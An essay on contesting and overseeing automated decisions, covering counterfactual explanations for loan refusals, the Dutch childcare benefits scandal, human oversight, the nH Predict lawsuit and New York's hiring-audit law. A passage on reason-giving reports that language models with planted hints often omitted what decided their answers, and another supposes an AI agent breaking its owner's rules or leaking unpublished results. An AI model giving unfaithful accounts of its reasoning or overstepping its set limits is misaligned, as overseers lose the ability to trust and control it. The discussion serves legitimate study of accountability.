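Suppose she learns that an otherwise identical person who earns €37,000 would get the loan. If she is right that two people this similar should get the same decision, the bank's model must be wrong about one of them. But the mistake might be approving the other person. Freiesleben and colleagues prove a general version of this. A counterfactual combined with a sound intuition that similar people deserve the same treatment shows that some decision near the applicant's case is wrong, but not that hers is.

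LIME proves even less. If it showed that larger debts improved her chances, she would have reason to think that the model was estimating some probabilities badly, but the errors might be too small to change any decision or might affect only other people. The researchers get a similar result for Anchors, a method that finds a set of facts that is enough to keep the model's decision the same in nearly all similar cases. If a short time at an address is enough for the model to refuse, and she rightly believes that a steady income should be enough for approval, the model makes a wrong decision in some similar case.

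All this assumes that her intuitions are correct, and they may not be. A bank can have good reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently. A very high income can come with irregular earnings and a greater risk of default. Any bank with a fixed limit will sometimes refuse one applicant and accept another who is almost identical.

The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because Freiesleben and colleagues set aside complaints that a model uses information it shouldn't. If Kenji can show that he would have got an interview had he been white, he doesn't have to prove that the model misjudged his abilities. Freiesleben and colleagues also ask what would justify reversing a decision, whereas Huang and Grote ask only what would justify reviewing it. An error close to the applicant's case may be a good reason to review the file.

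### Three kinds of evidence for reversing a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues think an applicant needs different evidence, and they describe three kinds.

Equally good models can disagree about the same person, a problem called predictive multiplicity. Developers make many choices that the data don't settle, and some are as arbitrary as the random numbers used to start training. Suppose another formula predicts repayment just as well, but subtracts 2 points for each €1,000 of debt and adds 4 for each year at an address. The applicant's score is then 70 − 16 + 8 = 62, and the bank would approve her, so she was refused only because the bank happened to use a different formula.

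The bank can measure this by training, say, 100 models that differ only in arbitrary choices. If 60 would refuse her and 40 approve her, at least 40 are wrong about her, whichever decision is correct. So if the bank picked its model from these at random, there was at least a 40% chance of a wrong decision. The bank has to draw the models at random and without looking at her data, because otherwise it could pick models that give the same decision it made.

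This information is useful, but it doesn't clearly justify reversing the decision. In the example, most of the models would still refuse her. A 60–40 split seems a better reason for a loan officer to examine the case than for the bank to approve it automatically. Agreement among the models also proves little if the data are wrong, since all 100 might refuse her because of a debt she doesn't have.

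The second kind of evidence is incorrect data that affected the result. If the applicant proves that she owes €6,000, and the bank's formula then gives her a score of 62, the bank can hardly defend the refusal without rejecting its own formula. This is the strongest of the three kinds of evidence and the easiest to understand. To present it, she needs to see the data the bank used and find out what result the model would give with the correct figures. The researchers call the ability to try other figures "what-if access".

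Thirdly, the model may leave out important facts. The applicant might have signed a contract for a better-paid job that starts next month, which the formula doesn't include. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence. They prove that with ideal predictions, using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. In practice the bank has no model that includes the contract, so she has to argue that it improves her chance of repaying enough to change the decision. She also chooses what to send, and might include the contract but not a letter warning that her new employer is in trouble, so the bank can't assume that extra evidence always improves its decision.

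A loan officer with real authority can help here because he can read the contract and ask about the employer. He might not be able to help with predictive multiplicity, because he wouldn't notice it unless somebody told him that other models gave different predictions.

The researchers argue that the GDPR arguably gives people rights to all three kinds of evidence, which goes well beyond what the Court of Justice required in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. They acknowledge that training extra models, answering queries and reading new evidence would be expensive for banks. They reply that a right to contest decisions is empty without the means to do so, and that a firm that can't provide those means perhaps shouldn't automate the decision. This argument is persuasive for showing people their data, which is cheap, but less so for training 100 models, especially for a small lender.

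### Letting applicants query the model

Huang and Grote propose letting each applicant ask the model a limited number of what-if questions, such as whether she would have qualified with a smaller debt or a different age. A case worker who knew the system would help her choose the questions. The applicant might start with the explanations for the refusal that she considers most likely, or spread her questions over different subjects.

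This makes explanation hacking harder, because the applicant decides which counterfactuals to see. It also uses things that only she knows. Vredenburgh's example of Kyle Behm, an applicant who did badly on employers' personality tests, shows why both the queries and the help matter. Behm knew that he had bipolar disorder and that it hadn't caused complaints in earlier jobs. He might not have thought to ask how the personality test affected his applications, but a case worker could have suggested it.

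The applicant would discover the bank's error about her debt through queries only if she thought to ask about debt. An easy improvement is to show her a form already filled in with the bank's data. She would see €8,000 in the debt box before asking anything, then enter €6,000 and see the score rise to 62.

Keeping the formula secret is difficult, at least for simple models. The applicant knows that she scored 56. She asks separately what she would score with €1,000 more income, €1,000 more debt and one more year at her address, and the answers are 58, 53 and 61. If she knows that the formula just adds up points, those three queries are enough to work out all of it. The bank could reveal less by answering only "approved" or "refused", but an honest applicant would also learn less.

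A complex model takes many more queries to copy, but applicants can pool their answers. If 5,000 people had ten queries each, they could collect 50,000 answers, so a per-person limit doesn't protect the model very well. Someone could also use the answers to infer sensitive information, and the technical protections against this work only if the number of queries is limited. A bank that has already published an interpretable model would have no formula to protect.

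The risk of gaming depends on what people change. If the applicant learns that a smaller debt would help and pays some of it off, she has probably become a safer borrower, and the bank loses nothing. But if she learns that a third year at her address would bring her to 61, she could falsely claim to have lived there for three years. The bank can reduce this risk by asking for proof of any figure that would change its decision. It can do less about people who honestly change something that earns points without making them more likely to repay. Huang and Grote add that well-off people usually find it easier to make such changes, so more openness could increase inequality.

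They do not say how much cost is acceptable, and neither their paper nor Freiesleben and colleagues' paper reports a trial with real applicants. A bank could run one fairly cheaply. It could plant known errors in practice files, give one group of volunteers a counterfactual, another a completed form and a third the form with ten queries, and then count the errors each group found.

Case workers would probably be the largest expense, since somebody has to pay them to handle every complaint, including the hopeless ones. But they may also notice patterns that no applicant can, because, as Vredenburgh suggests, an expert who hears from many people can put their information together. An applicant who finds someone else's debt on her file knows of only one clerical error, while a case worker who sees forty such files in a month has reason to ask the bank how it matches its customers' records.

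## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: who answers for a supported decision

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded back money that many could not repay. Parents who asked what was wrong with their claims often got no answer, whereas the refused loan applicant could at least ask her bank for the data it held about her. From 2013 to 2019 the authority used a risk model to help choose which claims to check, but an official made every decision. Philosophers disagree about who is responsible for harm in such cases, and the Dutch records are detailed enough to test their theories.

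### Small mistakes and large debts

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare, from a third for well-off families to 96% for poor ones. It pays in advance and works out the exact amount later, so there are always some families who have to return money. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which draws on a parliamentary inquiry, reports that a family could lose the whole benefit because a signature was missing or the parents had not paid their full share.

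Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year and the state pays 90% of it, or €10,800. The parents should pay the remaining €1,200 but pay only €1,000. A proportional rule would give them 90% of the €11,800 actually spent, so they would have to return €180. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they had to return the full €10,800.

If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the parent owed more than €3,000, the authority added a second label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", by default and without checking. Parents with this label lost the right to repay in instalments. Poor families tended to owe the most because they had received the most in benefits. The authority also had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself, which gave it a reason to recover money whether or not the accusation was correct.

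None of this required a model. The benefit law dates from 2005, and the government enforced it more harshly from 2011. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law for years, until October 2019.

### The model's part

The junior finance minister explained the model to parliament in a letter, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). Staff built the model in 2013 from applications that officials had already checked. The software identified features that were more common in incorrect applications, such as a long distance between home and nursery, and gave each feature a weight. Every month it gave new and changed applications for childcare and housing benefit a score from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Officials then checked as many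 of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for.

One of the several dozen features was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score. Staff included this feature partly because a gang had recently brought Bulgarians into the country to claim benefits in their names, and partly because they had found more mistakes in foreigners' applications. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, ruled in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. A foreign parent's right to the benefit depends on lawful residence, which the model had no feature for.

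Staff removed nationality from the childcare model in October 2018, but only because it no longer helped predict mistakes. The model also used the age of a person's citizen number, which indicated how long they had been in the country. The Ministerie van Financiën acknowledged in a 2022 letter, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, that this feature could also be linked to nationality.

According to the same letter, officials checked about 79,000 people the model had selected from 2014 to 2019. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented. The ministry stressed that nationality alone could never get anyone selected, and that most of those selected would probably still have been selected if one of their features had been different. It based the second claim on group averages, which cannot show that the claim holds for people who were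 only just selected.

Even perfect checking would not have made such a selection fair. Suppose 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 foreign parents apply, and 10% of each group have made a mistake. The model selects 50 Dutch and 200 foreign files for officials to check. If 10% of the selected files in each group contain mistakes, the officials correctly identify five Dutch and 20 foreign parents, while the other 95 Dutch parents who made mistakes are never checked. Every decision follows the rules, but foreign parents are four times as likely to face a demand for repayment.

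The Ministerie van Financiën and Amnesty International describe the immediate effect of selection differently. Amnesty writes that the authority suspended the family's payments. The ministry says that new applicants had to wait, sometimes for months, but that families already receiving the benefit kept it and waited only for any increase they had asked for. On either account, the model caused delay and scrutiny, while the law and the officials' instructions turned a small mistake into a debt of thousands of euros.

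Officials also singled out foreigners without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Many of the worst-treated families came to the authority's attention through investigations of childcare agencies, which began with tips and suspicions. The model's scores also reached some of those investigations. The ministry denied this in December 2021 and admitted it four months later. It is therefore unclear how many families were caught up in the scandal because of the model. Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of what went wrong.

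### What the reviewing officials knew

The officials who checked the files did not know why the model had selected each one and could not see the scores. They compared each application with the legal requirements and asked the parents for documents if something seemed wrong. If a document didn't arrive, or the authority failed to record it properly, the officials could wrongly reduce or stop the benefit.

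Hiding the score from a reviewer is defensible, because radiologists who saw a wrong rating for a mammogram tended to repeat it. An official who read "risk 0.93, not Dutch" might likewise have been more suspicious of the family. But even without the score, the officials knew that the system had picked the file because something was probably wrong with it. Since they did not know what, they had some reason to keep looking until they found a mistake, and under these rules almost any mistake was enough.

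Because the reasons were withheld, the people who handled the files every day also could not notice that nationality was helping to select those files. Nobody else was looking for this either. The Ministerie van Financiën admitted that staff had evaluated the model's technical performance, the handling of cases and the results it yielded, but had not thought enough about its purpose or its output as a whole.

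### Resignation, fines and compensation

In December 2020 the parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, and in January 2021 the entire cabinet resigned. It stayed on as a caretaker government, and a year later its prime minister, Mark Rutte, was leading a new cabinet. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation of the tax authority.

The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, issued two fines, both of which moved money from one part of the Dutch state to another. Its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) imposed the first, of €2.75 million, for three violations: keeping records of Dutch people's second nationalities, using nationality in the model, and using it in searches for organised fraud. The finance minister admitted all three. The second fine, of €3.7 million, was for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters, which listed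 270,000 people according to the news agency AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). Some of the parents were on it, but it covered more than benefits, as DutchNews (2022) reported. EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud 'black list'* adds that many of the entries were wrong and that the tax authority had no legal basis for keeping the list.

The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent whom the authority had wrongly accused. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received the money. About 70,000 had applied by the time applications closed, and in January 2025 a government commission was still advising on how to speed up the process. Amnesty International objected that the scheme paid nothing specifically for discrimination. In April 2022 the ministry was still considering whether it owed people anything for using the model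 on them.

Dutch authorities have not decided what to do about such models in general. In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*. Amsterdam had earlier tried to build a fairer welfare model.

### Whether there was a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can create a responsibility gap. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict and control what it does. If the machine changes its behaviour as it learns, they may be unable to do either, so it seems unfair to blame them, and there is nobody else to blame.

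There was no responsibility gap in the Dutch case, because the staff knew what they had put into the model and had been told what might be wrong with it. The model learned by adjusting its weights as officials checked more files, and nobody set each weight by hand. But people chose to give it nationality as a feature, and a deputy ombudsman questioned that choice in 2013, the year the model went into use.

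The way the model selected poor families is a better candidate for a responsibility gap. The software found that mistakes were common among parents who paid only a small share of the cost themselves, and parents with low incomes pay the smallest share. Perhaps nobody intended or predicted this. But at any time over six years, the authority could have spent an afternoon comparing the selected families with all the others. People who don't know something because they never checked can be responsible for not checking. Matthias's argument applies only to harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen or discovered, and very little of the harm in this case was like that.

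The problem of many hands fits the case much better. Parliament passed the law, ministers demanded tougher enforcement, managers wrote the instructions, data specialists built the model, officials signed the decisions, and judges upheld them. The journalist Jesse Frederik described the result as tens of thousands of victims but no culprits. Each contributor could say, often truthfully, that the harm depended on somebody else's decision. Unfair selection would have done much less damage under a proportional rule, and the all-or-nothing rule would have ruined fewer families if officials had not treated small mistakes as fraud.

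The Dutch state used two of the approaches Mark Bovens lists for dealing with the problem of many hands. It held the organisation responsible through the fines and compensation, and the people at the top responsible through the resignation. It did little to judge each person by their own contribution, which Bovens considers the morally best approach.

### Knowledge and control

Most philosophers accept two conditions for holding a person responsible for a harm, one about knowledge and one about control. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) states the knowledge condition as requiring that the person knew, or was in a position to know, what she was doing, including the likely consequences, the moral significance of the act and the alternatives. Someone who turns on a light and electrocutes a neighbour through a fault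 she could not have foreseen is responsible for flipping the switch but not for the death. The control condition requires that the person could have acted differently and that this could have changed the outcome.

A person can also be indirectly responsible. If she fails to meet one of the conditions through her own earlier fault, such as ignoring a warning, she may still be to blame for what followed.

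An official who demanded €10,800 from a family over €200 knew what the file contained and could guess what the demand would do to them. She did not know that their nationality had helped to get their file sent to her, so she was not responsible for discriminating in that way. She also had limited control, because she could decide whether the parents had paid their share, but the rules mostly determined how much they had to repay. She was responsible for the choices she did have, such as whether to tell parents which document was missing or to call someone a fraudster because of a late payment. Amnesty International reports that officials could apply that label however minor the mistake.

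The managers meet both conditions for much more of the harm. They knew the model used nationality and could have removed it in any month. They set the working instructions and decided which results to evaluate. If they did not know whom the model was selecting, they were indirectly responsible, because it was their job to find out.

The finance minister probably knew nothing about the model's features. But in 2016 and 2017 four public advisory bodies warned that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious debt, and in 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the harsh treatment of 232 families. From then on, ministers and parliament could have known about the repayments, and could have ordered more lenient treatment or proposed a new law. Their share of the responsibility is mainly for the repayment rule, which multiplied the damage and was worse than the model.

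The usual reply to the responsibility gap is that designers, managers and legislators remain answerable even if the software surprises them. The Dutch case supports this reply, but it also shows that someone has to establish what each of these people knew, which is difficult if the records are missing. The tax authority said it had used nationality in the model since 2013, but it had not documented how it trained the model before March 2016, so the regulator could confirm the violation only from that date.

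### The nearest human

The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for another way of misplacing responsibility. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the company and the technology. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but did not charge Uber. The driver was at fault, but Uber had designed a job in which she had to watch a car drive itself for hours and take over within seconds.

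In the Netherlands, the blame fell mostly on people senior to the reviewing officials, and none of those officials became publicly identified with the scandal. This outcome required an ombudsman, journalists, a regulator and a parliamentary inquiry to examine thousands of cases together. In a complaint about a single decision, the official's signature would have been the most visible fact.

Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge crashes in which a driver and an automated car had both made a mistake. The participants blamed the driver more than the car, as Elish's theory would predict. But they were judging short descriptions of imaginary crashes, and people may judge a tax official differently.

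The person supervising the system, however, may feel less responsible when it leaves them only one option. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone that ran into ten emergencies. Each time, they had seven seconds to choose from a list of six actions, but for some participants an AI system had blocked all but four, two or one. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. Participants left with one option felt less responsible than the others, and felt they had known less and caused less. Those with two, four or six options did not differ significantly from one another.

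Participants with a single option felt less responsible, but they did not hold the developer more responsible. If overseers in real jobs feel the same way, a system that leaves them no choice reduces the responsibility they feel without increasing anybody else's. Restricting the options improved decisions only when it left no choice, and it did so because the AI always kept the correct action available in the first nine emergencies. Employers might therefore be tempted to keep a person who can only click "confirm" and who would take the blame without being able to prevent anything. Faas and colleagues warn against making overseers scapegoats in this way. Their participants were laypeople with no real drone and nobody to hurt, and they rated only how responsible they felt, not how responsible they were.

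### Giving the decision-maker reasons

Baum and colleagues want a person in the loop because she is easy to identify and makes the decision herself, which avoids much of the problem of many hands. This arrangement seems likely to make her a moral crumple zone. They answer that she is truly responsible only if she also has an explanation of the system's recommendation.

In their example, Herbert, a personnel manager, has to fill a senior post. He considers April, a Black woman, one of the three best applicants. The company's software, which a trustworthy body has accredited, leaves her out of its top three without an explanation. The ranking may reflect a pattern that people with her qualifications tend to leave quickly for better jobs, or it may be biased against Black women. Herbert can't tell which. He may be discriminating against April if he follows the software or harming the company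 if he overrules it. Either choice is arbitrary, so he does not meet the knowledge condition.

Baum and colleagues argue that if Herbert and the software usually agree, the software is pointless, since it matters only when it could change his mind. This goes a little too far, because agreement can justifiably make him more confident. They concede that he can sometimes go by the software's track record, but point out that a company rarely learns whether a rejected applicant would have been better.

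Herbert needs an explanation that gives the considerations behind the recommendation, in the form one colleague would give another, such as "She will probably leave within a year." Software does not have reasons in the way people do, so Baum and colleagues use "reason" to mean information that played a part in producing the output. The explanation therefore has to be faithful to how the output was produced, which is demanding. Language models can easily produce such sentences, but in tests with planted hints they often left out what decided the answer. An unfaithful explanation might make Herbert feel able to answer for a decision when he is not.

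The Dutch case also shows that an explanation can inform an official without giving her much control. Suppose she had read that the model selected a family because the parents were not Dutch, paid a small share of the cost and lived 14 kilometres from the nursery. She would have recognised the discrimination and could have reported it, which would have been a real gain. But the signature would still have been missing, and she would still have had to demand the money.

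In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose moving the responsibility to whoever sets the system up. They discuss AI agents that take many small actions without asking, such as one that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of messages an hour. If she approved every reply, she might as well write them herself. Instead, she should set rules, values and limits in advance, specify when the agent must stop and ask her, and afterwards inspect what it did and revise the rules.

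If the agent then offends a journalist or reveals unpublished results, she has to explain herself to the people affected, even if she did nothing wrong, because she had the chance to take precautions. Baum and colleagues call this strict moral answerability. They also distinguish several possible failures: she may have set bad rules, the agent's developers may have translated them badly, the agent may have broken them, or she may have failed to inspect the results.

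Strict answerability describes the minister's position well, even though the Dutch model was not an agent and officials decided every case. The regulator held him responsible as the person in charge of the data, and nobody had to prove that he knew about the nationality feature. But answering without fault can become a ritual in which a minister accepts full responsibility and nothing follows. In Bovens's terms, there also has to be a forum that can ask further questions and impose consequences.

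### Whether oversight rules make things worse

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, quote his 2022 argument that such rules rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If they can't, the rules protect no one. Worse, the rules make a flawed system look acceptable, so an agency adopts software it could not otherwise have defended. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

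Wilson and colleagues call the misleading use of phrases like "human in the loop" "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They add that laws covering only fully automated decisions create an incentive for it.

Green has a strong case. In 2022 the Ministerie van Financiën assured parliament that the model had made no automatic decisions about anyone's benefit and that staff always decided. This was true, but having staff decide had protected nobody. The experiments on clinicians also support him, since trained people with good reason to be careful mostly failed to notice biased advice.

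The best reply is that this is an argument against untested oversight. In some trials, as in Swedish breast screening, people working with AI did better than people without it. Removing the official from the Dutch system would have left the selection and the law unchanged, and parents would have had nobody to phone. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe, which an organisation can measure. They also divide the work among three people. One checks individual outputs, another looks for patterns over weeks or months and can have the system changed, and a third enforces the legal rules.

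Green would probably accept much of this. He does not want to remove people, and he proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works before it starts. The disagreement is about what to do when there is no such evidence, which is usually the case. Green seems right that the agency should not yet use the system for a decision that could lead to a family losing its home. But it could reasonably start using a tool that puts routine letters in order and measure as it goes.

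### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Officials in the Dutch case never saw the model's score, so they could disagree with it without being punished. A lawsuit in the United States alleges that staff at the insurance group UnitedHealth did not have that freedom. The company used a tool called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or similar facility after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued in Minnesota, on behalf of other members too. They allege that the company stopped paying for care when the tool predicted that patients should be ready to leave, even if their doctors disagreed.

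They also allege that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined or dismissed those who did not. If this is true, staff had very little room for judgement. Suppose an employee handles 50 patients with predicted stays of 20 days each, or 1,000 days in total. A 1% margin would allow her ten extra days across all 50. She could let one patient with a bad infection stay ten days longer, but would then have to hold the other 49 to the prediction. Even if she had all the medical records and full formal authority, granting a second extension like that could put her job at risk.

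UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes decisions. The company says that the tool is a guide to what care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow the rules of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people.

The families' best-known claim, that the tool has a 90% error rate, doesn't follow from the fact that about nine in ten appealed refusals were overturned. By the families' own account, only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and those with the strongest cases are probably the most likely to do so. The two figures together do suggest that many wrong refusals stand because nobody challenges them.

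In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims, largely because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue. The contract claim matters here because UnitedHealth's documents told members that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The judge has not ruled on whether the allegations are true. If the case reaches a verdict, the court may have to decide whether staff made the decisions if they were formally free to disagree but could not do so in practice.

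### What real review takes

These cases suggest some practical conditions that a deployer can check before it relies on human review:

- The reviewer knows how often the system is wrong, and for which kinds of people. If there is a good reason to hide the score from her, somebody else examines what produced it.
- She has time to ask for missing documents and to talk to the affected person.
- She can choose a consequence that fits the mistake. An official who can only approve a benefit or reclaim all of it has too little control, however well she understands the file.
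- Her manager does not judge her by how often she agrees with the system or how much money she recovers.
- She can report a suspicious pattern to someone with the power to change the system, and that person has to reply.
- The deployer also checks a random sample of the cases that the system did not select, and compares the groups.

The Dutch authority checked some randomly selected applications, but it used them to train the model. It could have used them to find out whether foreign parents really made more mistakes. The Dutch Ministry of Finance has since said that data specialists need to hear regularly from the staff who check the files.

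These conditions cost money, and some reduce the savings that made the system attractive. A deployer that uses a model so that 20 people can do the work of 60 will struggle to give each reviewer an hour per file. It can review fewer files and check each one properly, as the Dutch authority's monthly list would have allowed, or it can accept that its reviewers will mostly sign off on files without checking them properly.

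An outside body also has to be able to check the system, because a deployer has little reason to publicise its own failures. In July 2017 the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, asked the tax authority about nationality, and the authority replied that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The regulator had only the authority's word for what the model did until April 2019, 21 months later, when its investigators visited the offices, questioned staff, demanded the model's scorecards and learned that the answer was wrong.

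## New York City's law on audits of hiring tools

The Dutch data protection regulator had to visit the tax authority's offices to learn what its model used. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (New York City Council, 2021) instead requires employers to have an independent auditor test their hiring software for bias, and to publish the results, before they use it. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the law as the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. Few employers have published an audit, and outsiders can't tell how many of the others were required to.

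### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to score, classify or recommend people for hiring or promotion, if employers use it to "substantially assist or replace" their own discretion. The law applies to screening at any stage, not just the final choice.

An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website, with the date it began using the tool. It must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The city began enforcing these duties in July 2023.

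The law requires the notice to allow candidates to request an alternative selection process. But the detailed rules, in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), do not require the employer to offer one, even when candidates are given instructions for requesting it. The law also does not entitle candidates to their scores or to the reason for a rejection.

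The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year would owe at most about $547,000, plus any fines for failing to notify candidates.

These duties fall on the employer, although most employers lease their tools from a vendor. Wright and colleagues explain that the city can regulate employers within its borders but not developers based elsewhere. As a result, neither the employer nor its auditor usually has direct access to the model or its training data.

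### The impact ratio

Suppose a tool advances 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, so the women's impact ratio is 0.28/0.40 = 0.70. The auditor repeats this for seven racial and ethnic groups and for the 14 combinations of those groups with sex. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants.

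The usual benchmark is the four-fifths rule, which comes from federal guidelines on employee selection. It treats a ratio below 0.80 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The tool in the example would have to advance 32 women to reach 0.80. The rule is a rough guide, and a ratio above or below 0.80 doesn't settle whether an employer has discriminated.

Local Law 144 does not set a minimum result that a tool must achieve in its audit. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance for employers from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, confirms that the law requires no specific action in response to audit results. In one worked example in the rules, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that ratio and keep using the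 tool without breaking Local Law 144, though it might well be breaking anti-discrimination laws.

### What the ratio leaves out

A tool that picked applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1.00 if there were enough applicants, so the ratio doesn't measure whether a tool finds good workers. A low ratio also doesn't prove that a tool is unfair, since American law sometimes allows a test that disadvantages a group if the test is job-related and necessary. An employer making that defence needs evidence that the scores predict good work, which the audit doesn't have to include. The audit also doesn't have to compare error rates, such as how often the tool rejects good applicants from each group, although error rates were central to the dispute over COMPAS.

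The required calculations cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so auditors don't have to look at disability, age or pregnancy. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, did badly on employers' personality tests. Such a test could get excellent ratios in an audit under this law even if it rejected every applicant with bipolar disorder.

Small numbers make many of the ratios unreliable. Even with 100 men and 100 women, the 12-point gap in the first example has a 95% interval from 1 point in women's favour to 25 points in men's. In another example from the rules, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Auditors may exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids publishing unreliable ratios but often leaves Indigenous applicants out of the results.

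For tools that give scores, the median is a poor point at which to compare groups. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it. The published ratio of these two rates is then 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) recommends measuring disparities across the whole range of scores, because employers set their own cut-offs.

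Many applicants also don't state their race or sex. Suppose 40 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women advance, a ratio of 0.90, and another 50 applicants left the question blank. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, 36 of 150 women advanced, and the true ratio would be 0.24/0.40 = 0.60. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for published audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing information, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.80. They acknowledge that their assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that applicants with missing information resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

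Finally, the audit need not examine how recruiters use the scores. Recruiters might ignore a biased ranking or phone only the men on a balanced one.

### How employers can exempt themselves

Under the department's rules, a tool substantially assists or replaces discretion only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

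This produces some odd results. The law applies to an employer that gives the score 40% of the weight and the interview and CV 30% each. It doesn't apply to an employer that gives the score and the interview 50% each, because the score doesn't outweigh the interview, even though this second employer relies on the tool more.

Few recruiters work with explicit percentages anyway, and a score's influence on them can be quite different from its official weight. An employer can say, and may sincerely believe, that its staff consider the whole application and treat the score as one factor among several. But the clinicians in the earlier experiments were also free to ignore the model, and its wrong advice still swayed them.

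New York mostly leaves employers to judge how strongly they rely on a hiring tool, and an employer that finds itself covered by the law has to pay for an audit. Nobody has to check an employer's conclusion that it is exempt. The employer doesn't have to file its reasons, and Wright and colleagues note that the law provides no formal way to challenge them. In the *SCHUFA* case, by contrast, courts examined how strongly lenders relied on a credit score.

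The rules are also limited to software in which a computer at least partly chose the inputs and their weights, so a points system that experts designed entirely by hand would probably fall outside the law, however biased its results were.

The best argument for the exemption is that it rewards employers for relying less on software. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City, although it used them elsewhere. But changing the description of a hiring process is much easier than changing the process. Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any system that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, however the employer describes its use. Their rule would cover some tools that have little effect on hiring decisions, but employers could no longer avoid an audit just by having a person approve the result.

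### The missing audits

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages as a job seeker might. The researchers verified the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

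The students found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Even among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, only 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or shops. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants.

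A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use an automated hiring tool, may have decided that it is exempt, or may have hidden the audit deep in its website. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

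Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.80, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet in interviews for a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate that rule. Several audit firms said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This can be rational, because the fines are small compared with the cost of a discrimination lawsuit, in which a published ratio of 0.70 might be evidence against the employer. The published audits therefore probably make hiring software look fairer than it is.

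Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. Of these audits, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.80. This is a share of audits rather than ratios, so it isn't directly comparable with the figure of nine in 386. A single audit can contain 23 ratios, and one low ratio, perhaps for a very small group, is enough to include it in the 53%.

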